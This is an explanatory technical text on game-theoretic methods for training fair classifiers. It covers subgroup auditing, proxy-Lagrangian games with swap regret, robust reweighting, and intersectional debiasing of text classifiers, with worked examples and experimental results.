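In this case, a multiplier player with separate constraints on race and sex has no violation to penalise, and an adversary that predicts only race or only sex from the decision can do no better than chance. Constraints on intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, would reveal the problem, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations.

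Nor can a designer protect every conceivable group. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class G of groups that simple rules on the protected attributes can define, such as "female and over 40". For false positive rates, they require that every group g in G satisfy

α(g) · |FP − FP(g)| ≤ γ.

FP is the overall false positive rate, FP(g) is the rate within the group, and α(g) is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and has a negative true outcome. The rule includes the factor α(g) because data on small groups are too sparse for reliable estimates, but this also leaves small groups with little protection. With γ = 0.005, a group with α(g) = 0.01 can have a false positive rate 50 percentage points away from the overall rate, and the rule places no limit on a group with α(g) below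 0.005.

### The strategies of the Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which the predictor is the Learner and the multiplier player is the Auditor. The Learner's pure strategies are the classifiers in a chosen class. The Auditor's pure strategies are to impose no penalty, or to pick one group and one direction, "rate too high" or "rate too low", and put a total weight C on that violation. The payoff is the Learner's error rate plus the weighted violation. Both players may randomise.

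Even if the classes of classifiers and groups are infinite, they can divide a fixed dataset in only finitely many ways, so the game is finite and has an equilibrium. Kearns and colleagues prove that if neither player can gain more than ν by changing strategy alone, the Learner's mixture has an error at most 2ν above that of the best fair mixture, and its unfairness exceeds γ by at most (1 + 2ν)/C for any group. They set C to 10 in their experiments, which makes the bound on this excess at least 0.1. That is several times the unfairness they found in unconstrained models, so only the experiments support this choice of C.

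The algorithm relies on two oracles instead of listing the groups. These are procedures assumed to solve cost-sensitive classification exactly, one for classifiers and one for groups. The Learner's best response works as before, with costs that reflect the groups the Auditor has named. In the Auditor's problem, including a person with a negative true outcome in the group has a cost that depends on how far the Learner's prediction for that person is from the overall false positive rate. The Auditor therefore has to predict the Learner's decisions from the protected attributes, which is the reverse of an attribute adversary's task.

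### The difficulty of finding the worst-treated group

This connection between auditing and prediction is also why auditing is hard. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all people. Kearns and colleagues prove, for acceptance rates, that:

- if some group has unfairness γ, then membership of that group, or of its complement, predicts the decisions with accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ;
- if some group predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + γ, then that group or its complement has unfairness of at least γ/2.

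In the gerrymandered example, black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points above average, so the unfairness for this group is 0.125. A rule that predicts acceptance only for black men misclassifies white women and no one else, so it is 75% accurate. Both statements hold, the second with equality.

Auditing is thus about as hard as finding a rule that predicts arbitrary labels slightly better than chance. Under complexity assumptions that were standard in 2018, no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that the problem remains hard when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution and each group is a halfspace, meaning everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold. Huang and Juba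 (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend this to thresholds of zero. If the cryptographic problem Learning With Errors is hard enough, no polynomial-time auditor is guaranteed to find a group with even a small fixed fraction of the worst group's unfairness.

These are worst-case results, so ordinary learning methods may still find unfair groups in a particular dataset. But an unfair group may exist even if such a method doesn't find one.

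### The provable algorithm and the practical one

Kearns and colleagues give two ways to play the game. The one with proven convergence uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, in which the Learner adds random noise to its accumulated costs before it responds. In each round, the Learner does this many times with fresh noise, and the Auditor responds to the resulting sample of classifiers. The noise keeps the Learner from overreacting to the Auditor's latest choice. With perfect oracles, the average strategies come within ν of an equilibrium with probability 1 − δ after 4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴ rounds, where n is the number of records. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 6.6 million rounds, each with many calls to the oracles.

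The experiments use fictitious play instead. In each round, both players respond to the average of their opponent's past plays. The Learner needs one oracle call per round and the method adds no random noise, but the theory guarantees convergence only in the limit, with no useful bound on the number of rounds.

### Results on four datasets

The first test used data on 1,994 US communities to predict whether each was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The groups were halfspaces over 18 protected attributes, mostly racial percentages and incomes by race. Linear regression replaced both oracles. Most runs had nearly converged after 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from 12% error with unfairness of 0.025 to 21% error with no unfairness. Predicting low crime everywhere would also give no unfairness, but with 30% error.

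*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same team, added data on law students, school pupils and incomes. On the crime data, unfairness fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 12% to 16%. An unfairness of 0.026 could mean a 26-point gap for a group with α(g) = 0.1. On the pupils' data, the algorithm removed all measured unfairness while error rose by 2 points. The algorithm settled within thousands of rounds on the law school data, but was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds on a sample of the Adult income data.

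The team also tested whether gerrymandering arises unintentionally. They trained models with Agarwal and colleagues' method, constraining one protected attribute at a time, and then audited them for unfairness to subgroups. On three of the four datasets (all but the law school data), these models were considerably less fair to subgroups than models from the subgroup algorithm. This is good evidence that constraints on single attributes are often not enough to protect subgroups.

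The evidence that the algorithm achieves subgroup fairness is weaker. The team measured all the results on the training data, and the pupils' dataset has only 396 records. The regression-based Auditor can also miss unfair groups, so its measurements are lower bounds on unfairness. To test whether it was missing any, the team reduced the crime data to two protected attributes and examined 400 subgroups directly. At the start, 61% of them had unfairness above 0.02, and after 1,301 rounds none exceeded 0.0028. The Auditor therefore worked well here, but the search is easy with only two attributes, so this result doesn't establish how much the Auditor misses with 18.

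### An adversary that also reweights the data

A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on a slightly different population. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, show this on COMPAS with an existing preprocessing method. The resulting classifier had a demographic parity gap of at most 0.02 on the training data. After they reweighted the records, the gap was at least 0.2, although the distribution of each feature looked almost the same.

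For example, a classifier might approve 50% of men and 50% of women. If we increase the weight of approved men and refused women by 20% and reduce everyone else's by 20%, each sex keeps its total weight, but the weighted approval rates become 60% for men and 40% for women.

Mandal and colleagues let the adversary control these weights in two nested games. In the outer game, the adversary chooses weights that maximize the classifier's loss, and the learner responds with a classifier that must be fair under every permitted weighting. The learner finds that classifier by solving the inner game, whose Lagrangian has one constraint for each pair of groups and each weighting on a fine grid. The number of constraints is exponential in the number of records, but the adversary only has to find the one with the largest gap between groups. Once each group's total weight is fixed, the gap is linear in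 the individual weights, so a linear program can find the worst weighting. The adversary repeats this for a grid of group totals and keeps the largest gap.

Their theorem covers every possible weighting of the training records, which is too strict for demographic parity. The adversary could put all the men's weight on one approved man and all the women's weight on one refused woman, so only a classifier that treats everyone almost identically would meet the requirement. But in the experiments they kept the multiplier bound at or below 1 and ran the inner game for only 5 or 10 rounds, so training probably enforced the constraints only partially.

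They tested logistic regression on four datasets of about 2,000 records each, using weights that differed from equal weights by at most a fraction ε. As ε grew, their classifier's fairness gap rose more slowly than those of three earlier methods on most of the datasets, for both demographic parity and equalized odds. Accuracy on unweighted test data fell by at most 5–10%. On the same unweighted data, their classifier was about as fair as the others, except on COMPAS, where the fairness gaps differed by up to 12%. The method therefore seems worth using only if the population is likely to change.

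### Neural networks and inexact best responses

All these guarantees require a learner that can find the best classifier against the current penalties, which training a neural network doesn't ensure. Mandal and colleagues prove that if the learner's answer in the outer game is always within α of the best, the final bound on the loss worsens by only α. The proof for Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm also holds with this kind of error, which adds α to ν. With α = 0.05, the error rate could be 10 points above that of the best fair mixture, even after unlimited rounds.

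In practice, nobody knows α for a given network, because calculating it requires the lowest achievable loss. The stopping rule has the same weakness because it computes a best response to estimate how much the predictor could gain. A poor response makes the gain look too small and can stop the algorithm early. These effects appear even with linear models. In the four-dataset study, a few models constrained only on single attributes were both more accurate and fairer to subgroups than the subgroup algorithm's best models, which would be impossible with exact best responses.

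An inexact learner mainly reduces accuracy, since anyone can still measure the error rates of a few known groups. An inexact auditor is more dangerous when there are many groups, because any group it misses is unprotected and the model appears fairer than it is.

The mixture also requires a lot of computation, because it contains a separately trained model for each round. This is practical for thousands of linear regressions but usually not for thousands of large networks. Keeping one network and taking a single gradient step per round requires less computation, but it gives up both the best response and the mixture, which together guaranteed an approximate equilibrium. It also requires a smooth substitute for the error rates, which give no useful gradient.

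## Constraints with no usable gradient: the proxy-Lagrangian game

In their 2018 work on two-player games, Cotter and colleagues made it possible to train with gradients under rate constraints by giving each player a different version of the constraints. This means the game is no longer zero-sum, and its guarantees depend on a different kind of equilibrium.

### Why a rate constraint has no gradient

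A typical constraint is the 80% rule found in some US laws. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, apply it by requiring each group's positive prediction rate to be at least 80% of the overall rate. The invented lender approved 38% of women and 49% of all applicants, so for women the violation is

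v = 0.8 × 0.49 − 0.38 = 0.012.

Suppose the lender's model approves everyone with a score above zero, and one refused woman has a score of −0.03. A small change in the weights raises her score to −0.02, but she is still refused, so v stays at 0.012. If her score passes zero, v drops to 0.006, and approving one more woman brings it to 0.

v is therefore a step function of the weights, with a slope that is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps. The predictor's gradient contains this slope multiplied by λ, so raising λ has no effect on training.

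The formula in the earlier paper instead requires 80% of all positive predictions to go to the minority, but its gradient has the same defect.

The usual remedy is to replace each count with a smoother function, such as the hinge. With the hinge, a person with score s adds max(0, 1 − s) to the count of refusals and max(0, 1 + s) to the count of approvals. The woman with a score of −0.03 now adds 1.03 refusals, and raising her score reduces this number, so training has a gradient to follow. But a woman approved with a score of 0.2 still adds 0.8 of a refusal. A model may therefore have to go well beyond what the real rule requires to satisfy the hinge version.

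### A game with no pure equilibrium

Even when the constraints are smooth, training may be unable to settle. Cotter and colleagues give an example in which the predictor chooses a point in a rectangle. The task loss is strictly concave, and three linear constraints restrict the permitted points to a triangle. For any fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is also strictly concave, so the predictor's best response is always a corner of the rectangle. Every corner violates a constraint, so the multiplier player can always gain by raising a multiplier, and the game has no pure equilibrium.

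Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a one-dimensional example that is easier to calculate. The predictor chooses x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The best permitted choice is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. The Lagrangian is cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5).

- If λ is below 1, the predictor's best response is π/2. This violates the constraint by 0.5, so the multiplier player raises λ.
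- If λ is above 1, the best response is 0. This leaves 0.5 to spare, so the multiplier player lowers λ.
- If λ is exactly 1, the two responses are equally good, but the multiplier player still wants to change λ after either one.

A mixed equilibrium does exist at λ = 1, with the predictor playing 0 and π/2 with equal probability. The average violation is then zero, and neither player can gain by changing strategy. The average loss of 0.5 is better than 0.87, but half of the draws break the constraint by a wide margin. Ramirez and colleagues also prove that no fixed penalty leads to π/6. Plain gradient steps by the two players do not converge there either, although damped multiplier updates do.

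Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, observed similar behaviour when they trained a network with 10 hidden units on the COMPAS criminal records. Its error and constraint violations kept oscillating. This is consistent with the absence of a pure equilibrium, but badly chosen step sizes can also cause oscillation.

### A proxy for the predictor only

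The multiplier player doesn't need the slope of v, only its value, so it can simply count decisions. Cotter and colleagues therefore give the smooth substitute to the predictor alone and call it a proxy constraint. Write ṽ_g for the proxy of constraint g, which must never be smaller than the true violation v_g. The players' aims are:

- predictor: minimise λ₀ T(θ) + Σ λ_g ṽ_g(θ) over θ
- multiplier player: maximise Σ λ_g v_g(θ) over λ

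The weights λ₀ and λ_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The new weight λ₀ applies to the task loss and adds nothing to the multiplier player's payoff. If the model violates a constraint, the multiplier player gains by moving weight to that constraint. If every constraint holds strictly, the multiplier player does best by putting all the weight on λ₀. A high λ₀ therefore indicates that the current model satisfies the constraints.

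This game is not zero-sum. When the refused woman's score rises from −0.03 to −0.02, the proxy falls and the predictor gains, but the true violation stays the same, so the multiplier player loses nothing.

This change makes an ordinary equilibrium much harder to find. Even when both players have finitely many strategies, finding one in a game that is not zero-sum is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, for which no fast general algorithm is known. Cotter and colleagues instead use a weaker equilibrium, defined by what each player could have gained in hindsight.

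### Swap regret

A player's external regret is the extra payoff it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round. Low external regret is enough for the predictor, but the multiplier player needs low swap regret. Swap regret compares the player's choices with rules that replace every use of a strategy *a* with some strategy *b*, where *b* can differ for each *a*.

Take a game with one constraint for women and one for Black applicants. In each of two rounds, the multiplier player puts all its weight in one place:

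| | Weight on | Violation, women | Violation, Black applicants | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Task loss | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Round 2 | Constraint for Black applicants | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The multiplier player earns 0.2 in total. It would have earned 0 by always choosing the task loss, −0.1 by always choosing the women's constraint, and 0.1 by always choosing the constraint for Black applicants, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned 0.4 if it had replaced every choice of the task loss with the women's constraint, so its swap regret is 0.2, or 0.1 per round.

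The algorithm's final mixture draws each round's model with probability proportional to that round's λ₀. Here the mixture contains only the first model, which violates the women's constraint by 0.2, a problem that external regret would not have revealed.

To keep swap regret low, the multiplier player maintains a separate set of weights for each strategy it might replace, and updates each set by exponentiated gradient. It then plays the λ that these replacements leave unchanged.

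### Near-optimal and nearly fair, with a catch

Let ε_P be the predictor's external regret per round, ε_M the multiplier player's swap regret per round, and λ̄₀ the average weight on the task loss. The guarantees follow in three steps:

1. Consider the rule that moves all weight from the task loss to constraint g. It would raise the multiplier player's average payoff by the average of λ₀v_g, which therefore cannot exceed ε_M. Dividing by λ̄₀ gives the mixture's average violation of constraint g, which is at most ε_M / λ̄₀.
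2. Putting all the weight on the task loss would pay nothing, so the multiplier player's actual average payoff is at least −ε_M. The proxies are never smaller than the true violations, so the predictor's average penalty is also at least −ε_M.
3. Compare the predictor with a fixed model that satisfies every proxy constraint. That model never pays a positive penalty, so the mixture's average task loss exceeds the model's by at most (ε_P + ε_M) / λ̄₀.

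In the two-round example, ε_M = 0.1 and λ̄₀ = 0.5, so the bound on the violation is 0.2, exactly the violation that occurred.

The mixture approximately satisfies the true constraints, but because of the third step, its accuracy is guaranteed only relative to models that satisfy the stricter proxies. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is no better than the one from giving both players the proxies. They expect better results in practice because more models satisfy the true constraints than the proxies.

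With hinge proxies, there may even be no model to compare with. Suppose the lender applies the 80% rule to both men and women. For any score s, max(0, 1 + s) and max(0, 1 − s) add up to at least 2. The average of the two groups' proxies, weighted by group size, is therefore at least 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, so no model can satisfy both proxies, although approving everyone satisfies both true constraints. The experiment on Adult below also protects both women and men, so hinges of this form would have the same problem there.

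The bound on violations is useful only if λ̄₀ is not too small. If some model satisfies every proxy by a margin γ, and the task loss varies by at most B, then

λ̄₀ ≥ (γ − ε_P − ε_M) / (γ + B).

With γ = 0.1, B = 1 and both regrets at 0.01, λ̄₀ could be as low as 0.07, which allows a violation of 14 percentage points. When no model satisfies the proxies, this formula gives no lower limit on λ̄₀, but the lender can still measure it during training.

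Both regrets shrink with the square root of the number of rounds if the task loss and the proxies are convex in the weights, as in a linear model with hinge proxies. For a neural network, the proof again needs an oracle, so in practice Cotter and colleagues use ordinary gradient steps without the guarantee.

### From many models to m + 1

Like the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, this one produces a mixture with a model for every round. Cotter and colleagues reduce the mixture with a linear program. They measure each candidate's task loss T_t and its true violations v_{g,t}, then choose probabilities p_t that

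minimise Σ p_t T_t, subject to Σ p_t v_{g,t} ≤ ε for every constraint g.

The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1. The original mixture meets these conditions for a suitable ε, so the best solution is at least as good on the same data. A search finds the smallest ε for which a solution exists.

Suppose there is one constraint and three candidate models. The first has 14% error and a violation of 3 points, the second has 16% error and 1 point to spare, and the third has 20% error and 5 points to spare. Drawing the first model a quarter of the time and the second three quarters gives an average violation of zero and an error of 15.5%. Mixing the first and third to get the same average violation gives an error of 16.25%, so the program gives the third no weight.

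With m constraints, the linear program has an optimal solution that uses at most m + 1 models, because some optimal solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. With 100 candidate models and four fairness constraints, at least 100 conditions hold with equality at a corner. One is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most four are fairness constraints, so at least 95 probabilities must be zero. At most five models remain, however many rounds the training took. Users still get a model chosen at random, but a small set of models is much easier to store and test.

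### The test on Adult

Cotter and colleagues tested the method with linear models that predicted income on the Adult census data. They protected four overlapping groups: women, men, Black people and White people. For each group, the true positive rate had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models during training and applied the linear program to them.

The table gives results on test data. Each group column shows that group's true positive rate as a percentage of the overall rate. "Hinge for both" means both players used the smoothed constraints, so the game was still zero-sum.

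| Method | Models in mixture | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge for both | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 126% |
| Hinge for both, reduced | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Proxy for predictor only | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Proxy for predictor only, reduced | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The unconstrained model found too few high earners among women and Black people. When both players used the hinge, the model overshot the 95% target, which added 1.3 points of error even after the reduction. The proxy game matched the unconstrained model's accuracy but narrowly missed the target for both groups. Men and White people stayed above 97% throughout.

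The reduced proxy mixture met the target on the training data, at 95.0% for both groups. The small shortfall on the test data is well within what chance could produce, because the test set contains so few high-earning women. The experiment is good evidence that the hinge was too strict here, but it covers only linear models on one dataset.

### Results on seven datasets

The follow-up by Cotter and colleagues covers seven datasets, including four from Google, and reports more mixed results. It also tests a simpler variant of the proxy game, in which the multiplier player uses ordinary gradient steps and does not control its swap regret. On the training data, this variant's reduced mixture had lower error than the hinge mixture on six of the seven datasets, with no greater constraint violation. The test data usually showed a trade-off between error and constraint violation, and Cotter and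 colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

One of the Google tasks was to decide whether two business listings describe the same business. The constraints set minimum true positive rates for 16 countries, among other groups. On test data, the unconstrained network had 15.2% error and a worst violation of 23.6 points. The hinge mixture reduced the violation to 2.8 points but raised the error to 25.4%. The proxy mixture with swap regret had 19.8% error and a violation of 9.0 points. Either mixture could be preferable, depending on how strictly the constraints must be met.

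The researchers found no clear evidence that swap regret is worth the extra complexity, although it gave better results on one Google task. On a new split of Adult, the swap-regret mixture's worst violation was 1.8 points in training but 5.6 on test data, the same as the unconstrained model's test violation. The constraint for Black people was hard to generalise because it depended on just 345 high earners in the training data.

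They also compared the mixtures with single models. Their preferred way to choose a single model is to rank the saved models by training loss and by worst violation, then pick the one whose poorer rank is best. With the simpler proxy variant, the chosen model satisfied the constraints on the Adult and COMPAS test data, with about the same error as the unconstrained model. These results have no theoretical guarantee, and the COMPAS test set has only 1,225 people, but they suggest that a mixture is often unnecessary. Keeping the last model is riskier. With hinges for both players on COMPAS, the last model had a worst violation of 10.0 points on test data, compared with 10.8 for the unconstrained model, and it made more errors.

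### Different data for each player

A network that satisfies a constraint on its training data can violate it on new people from the same population. A large network may memorise every training example, which gives every group a true positive rate of 100%. The multiplier player then has no violation to penalise, however unequal the network's errors are on new data.

Cotter and colleagues address this by having the predictor minimise its loss on a training set while the multiplier player measures violations on a separate validation set. The players again have different payoffs, so the analysis of the proxy game still applies, with or without proxy constraints.

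The validation set has to support the choice of only a few multipliers, not thousands of network weights. For an idealised version of the algorithm, the researchers prove that, with probability 1 − δ, each constraint's value on the validation set differs from its true value by less than

B√{[m ln(10C/ε) + ln(2m/δ)] / 2n}.

Here n is the size of the validation set, m the number of constraints, ε the accuracy of the optimisation, B the range of a constraint's value for one person, and C a limit on the size of the losses. The size of the network does not appear in the bound. With n = 16,280, m = 4, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and B = C = 1, the bound is about 3 percentage points. But calculating the rate for a group that makes up a tenth of the data requires dividing by 0.1, so B is about 10 and the bound exceeds 30 points, which guarantees little for small groups.

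The experiments used simpler gradient methods without this guarantee. The baseline gave both players all the training data, whereas the new method gave each player half. The table shows test results for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Dataset and method | Error | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, no constraints | 15.6% | 7.5 points |
| Adult, same data for both players | 15.6% | 1.1 points |
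| Adult, different data | 16.9% | 0.5 points |
| COMPAS, no constraints | 35.3% | 4.6 points |
| COMPAS, same data for both players | 35.3% | 3.8 points |
| COMPAS, different data | 37.8% | 0.4 points |

The constraint was the 80% rule on Adult and a limit on differences in true positive rates on COMPAS. On COMPAS, separating the data produced almost all of the improvement. On Adult, ordinary constraints had already removed most of the violation, and separating the data removed another 0.6 points but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Constraints also generalised better on the US communities crime data, but not on the business listings, where the worst violation was about 7 points with either method.

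The researchers chose networks too complex for Adult and COMPAS so that the networks would overfit. In a simulation, the method helped most with the largest networks and least with linear models. The experiments don't include the obvious alternative of using all the data and setting a stricter constraint. The work on seven datasets recommends such a safety margin, which might achieve the same fairness with less loss of accuracy.

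### Software and larger models

The Google team released its code as a library, TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO). *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes TFCO as no longer actively maintained. The Cooper library takes much of its design from TFCO but works with PyTorch, which many researchers now prefer. The user supplies the task loss and the constraint violations, and the library updates the network and the multipliers. Cooper supports proxy constraints, and its simplest method takes one gradient step for each player and keeps a single network.

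These tools let the user specify the required outcome directly, instead of a trade-off weight such as α. Ramirez and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with a learned multiplier on a small classification task from the Google team's work. The average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried, spanning six orders of magnitude, brought the average within a percentage point of the target. With the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 runs reached it. A finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run, while learning the multiplier added only about 5% to the time of one run.

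Researchers now also use multiplier players to train much larger models. Ramirez and colleagues list image classifiers with a limit on the number of active weights, fairness constraints across 100 subgroups, and safety thresholds for language models. *Safe RLHF* (2024), the language-model example, uses constrained optimisation to balance helpfulness against harmfulness in models trained on human feedback. These applications all use the Lagrangian game, but not necessarily separate proxy constraints, which are needed only when the true constraint has no usable gradient.

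## The zero-sum game applied to text classifiers: Subramanian et al.

Most of the experiments with multiplier players described above used tables of personal records. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, applied the same game to neural text classifiers, using data in which each person has several protected attributes. They compared it with INLP, which repeatedly deletes directions from a finished representation, and asked whether either method works better when training takes intersectional groups into account.

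### From four attributes to 80 groups

The gerrymandered classifier of Kearns and colleagues accepted equal shares of each race and each sex, but no black women and no white men. Whether training can prevent this depends on which groups it compares. Subramanian and colleagues define three collections of groups. With k attributes of two values each, they are:

- Independent groups, whose members share one value of one attribute, such as all women. There are 2k of them.
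- Intersectional groups, whose members share a value of every attribute, such as white women if the attributes are race and sex. There are 2ᵏ, and they do not overlap.
- Gerrymandering groups, whose members share values of any selection of the attributes. These overlap, and they include all the independent and intersectional groups.

For each attribute, a gerrymandering group either fixes one of the two values or ignores the attribute, which gives 3ᵏ combinations for k attributes. One of these ignores every attribute and so describes the whole population. The paper gives the number of groups as 3ᵏ, but its later count of 80 groups for four attributes leaves out the whole population.

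| | Two attributes | Four attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 8 |
| Intersectional | 4 | 16 |
| Gerrymandering | 8 | 80 |

### The constraint and its weight

The network must minimise its task loss T(θ) subject to

γ_g |φ_g(θ) − φ(θ)| ≤ ν for every group g.

Here φ is the true positive rate for everyone and φ_g is the rate within group g, so the criterion is equal opportunity. The slack ν sets how large a deviation the designer tolerates. The weight γ_g is the number of people or texts in the group divided by the number of positives among them.

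Suppose the task is to detect hate speech and ν = 0.1. If half of a group's tweets are hateful, γ_g = 2 and the group's true positive rate may differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points. If a tenth are hateful, γ_g = 10 and the limit is 1 point. Kearns and colleagues' rule relaxes the limit for small groups, whereas this weight tightens it for groups with few positives relative to their size. The drawback is that, among groups of equal size, the strictest limit applies to the noisiest true positive rate, because that rate is calculated from the fewest positives. Subramanian and colleagues also tried γ_g = 1 for every group but do not report which version produced their selected models.

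### One round of the game

The payoff is the Lagrangian T(θ) + Σ λ_g ψ_g(θ), where ψ_g = γ_g |φ_g − φ| − ν is the violation for group g. The players take turns moving while the other's choice stays fixed.

In an invented set of 200 tweets by women and 400 by men, each group has 100 hateful tweets. The network finds 60 of the women's hateful tweets and 80 of the men's, so its overall detection rate is 70% and each group's rate is 10 points away from that. With weights of 2 for women and 4 for men, and ν = 0.1, the violations are 0.1 for women and 0.3 for men. Both multipliers start at 0.2.

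1. The predictor considers a change that would find five more of the women's hateful tweets but raise the task loss by 0.02 through false alarms. Both groups would then be 7.5 points from the overall rate, with violations of 0.05 and 0.2. The penalty would fall by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03. This is more than 0.02, so the predictor makes the change.
2. The multiplier player adds each remaining violation to its multiplier, using a step size of 1. The multipliers become 0.25 for women and 0.4 for men.

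In the next round, detecting another five of the women's hateful tweets would reduce the penalty by 0.0525, so the predictor could lower its total loss even with a larger increase in task loss. Missing five more of the men's hateful tweets would reduce the penalty by the same amount, because the constraint measures only the gap between the rates.

### Was the game zero-sum?

Subramanian and colleagues call this a two-player zero-sum game, and as written it is one, since both players use the same Lagrangian. But they trained their models with TFCO, a library built around proxy constraints.

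As they point out, the true rates are not differentiable. The constrained models still became fairer, so the predictor was almost certainly trained on a smooth substitute. The paper does not say whether the multiplier player used the same substitute or the true rates. The game is zero-sum only if both players used the same substitute.

The library's defaults suggest the second. According to Google Research's *TensorFlow Constrained Optimization (TFCO)* (2019), its functions for building rate constraints give the predictor a hinge and the multiplier player an exact count by default. The library's ordinary Lagrangian and proxy-Lagrangian optimisers both use the proxies to update the network when a problem includes them, so with the default settings the game would not be zero-sum under either optimiser.

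The method may also depart from the theory in its choice of final model. The guarantees of Cotter and colleagues apply to a mixture of models from many rounds, but Subramanian and colleagues apparently chose single networks after varying the number of rounds, up to 100 for tweets and 500 for biographies. Their evidence for fairness therefore comes from the test data rather than from an equilibrium guarantee.

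### Nullspace projection for several attributes

With several attributes, each round of INLP needs several linear classifiers instead of one. The simplest extension stacks their weight vectors into a matrix and removes every direction any of them uses. With 80 groups, this removes up to 80 dimensions per round, and on the hate-speech data the network's performance dropped drastically after four rounds.

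Subramanian and colleagues instead delete only the principal component of the stacked weights, the one direction that accounts for most of their size. Suppose a representation has three numbers and two classifiers have weights (3, 1, 0) and (−3, 1, 0). The simple extension deletes the first two numbers. Their version deletes only the first, which both classifiers mainly rely on. A later round can delete the second if it still reveals anything. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness on the development data, which the researchers used to compare settings.

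The choice of groups matters here too. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for white women and men of colour and −1 for white men and women of colour, and that all four groups are the same size. The number averages zero for each sex and each race, so a linear classifier that predicts only sex or only race cannot use it. A linear classifier that separates white women from everyone else can use it, because the number averages 1 for white women and −1/3 for everyone else.

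### Hate speech and biographies

The first test used an existing collection of English tweets, with about 23,000 for training and 5,000 each for development and testing. The network was a biGRU, which reads a text in both directions. The four attributes were the author's sex, age, race (white or other) and location (in the US or elsewhere). These attributes were inferred rather than self-reported, as Lalor, Yang and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (2022), so some authors may be in the wrong group.

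The second test was to tell nurses from surgeons by their online biographies, with about 13,000 for training and 5,400 for testing. A small network made the prediction from BERT's summary vector for each text. The attributes were gender and whether the person lived in a wealthy country, which software inferred from the first sentence with 93% accuracy in a manual check. In these data, 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women.

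Subramanian and colleagues measured each gerrymandering group's violation as the distance between its true positive rate and the overall rate, then took the average and the maximum over all groups. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positives found. From the models that lost no more than 5% of performance on the development data, they chose the one with the lowest average violation. The table shows the test results for the models chosen this way.

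| Model | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: maximum | Tweets: average | Biographies: F1 | Biographies: maximum | Biographies: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.806 | 0.338 | 0.102 | 0.955 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| INLP, independent | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.949 | 0.291 | 0.087 |
| INLP, intersectional | 0.785 | 0.312 | 0.083 | 0.956 | 0.313 | 0.090 |
| INLP, gerrymandering | 0.778 | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.917 | 0.242 | 0.090 |
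| Constraints, independent | 0.777 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.953 | 0.134 | 0.041 |
| Constraints, intersectional | 0.772 | 0.254 | 0.063 | 0.949 | 0.225 | 0.065 |
| Constraints, gerrymandering | 0.759 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.951 | 0.170 | 0.049 |

The constrained models were fairer than the INLP models on both datasets. On the tweets, constraints on all 80 groups cut the maximum violation from 0.338 to 0.135, while F1 fell from 0.806 to 0.759. On the biographies, constraints on single attributes did best, reducing the maximum violation from 0.350 to 0.134 with almost no loss in performance.

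Subramanian et al. describe the model with 80 constraints as the fairest on the tweets, with the lowest maximum and average violations, but their results support only the claim about the maximum. Constraints on the eight independent groups gave a lower average violation, 0.048 against 0.059, and a higher F1. When the researchers allowed a 10% loss of performance, constraints on independent groups again gave a lower average violation than constraints on gerrymandering groups (0.031 against 0.047) but a higher maximum (0.274 against 0.150). The better choice on the tweets therefore depends on whether the aim is to protect the worst-treated group or to reduce the average violation.

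The results for INLP are also mixed, although Subramanian and colleagues conclude that it benefits in particular from intersectional groups. With a 10% loss allowed on the tweets, INLP with all 80 groups had the smallest violations of the three INLP versions, at about the same F1. But with a 5% loss allowed, its maximum violation was 0.453, worse than with no debiasing. On the biographies, it lowered the maximum violation, but F1 fell to 0.917 and the average violation was no better than with the other versions.

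### Why single attributes may be enough

*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) credits Subramanian and colleagues with showing that methods based on independent groups are prone to gerrymandering. For the constrained models, the results support this claim only on the tweets and only for the worst-treated group.

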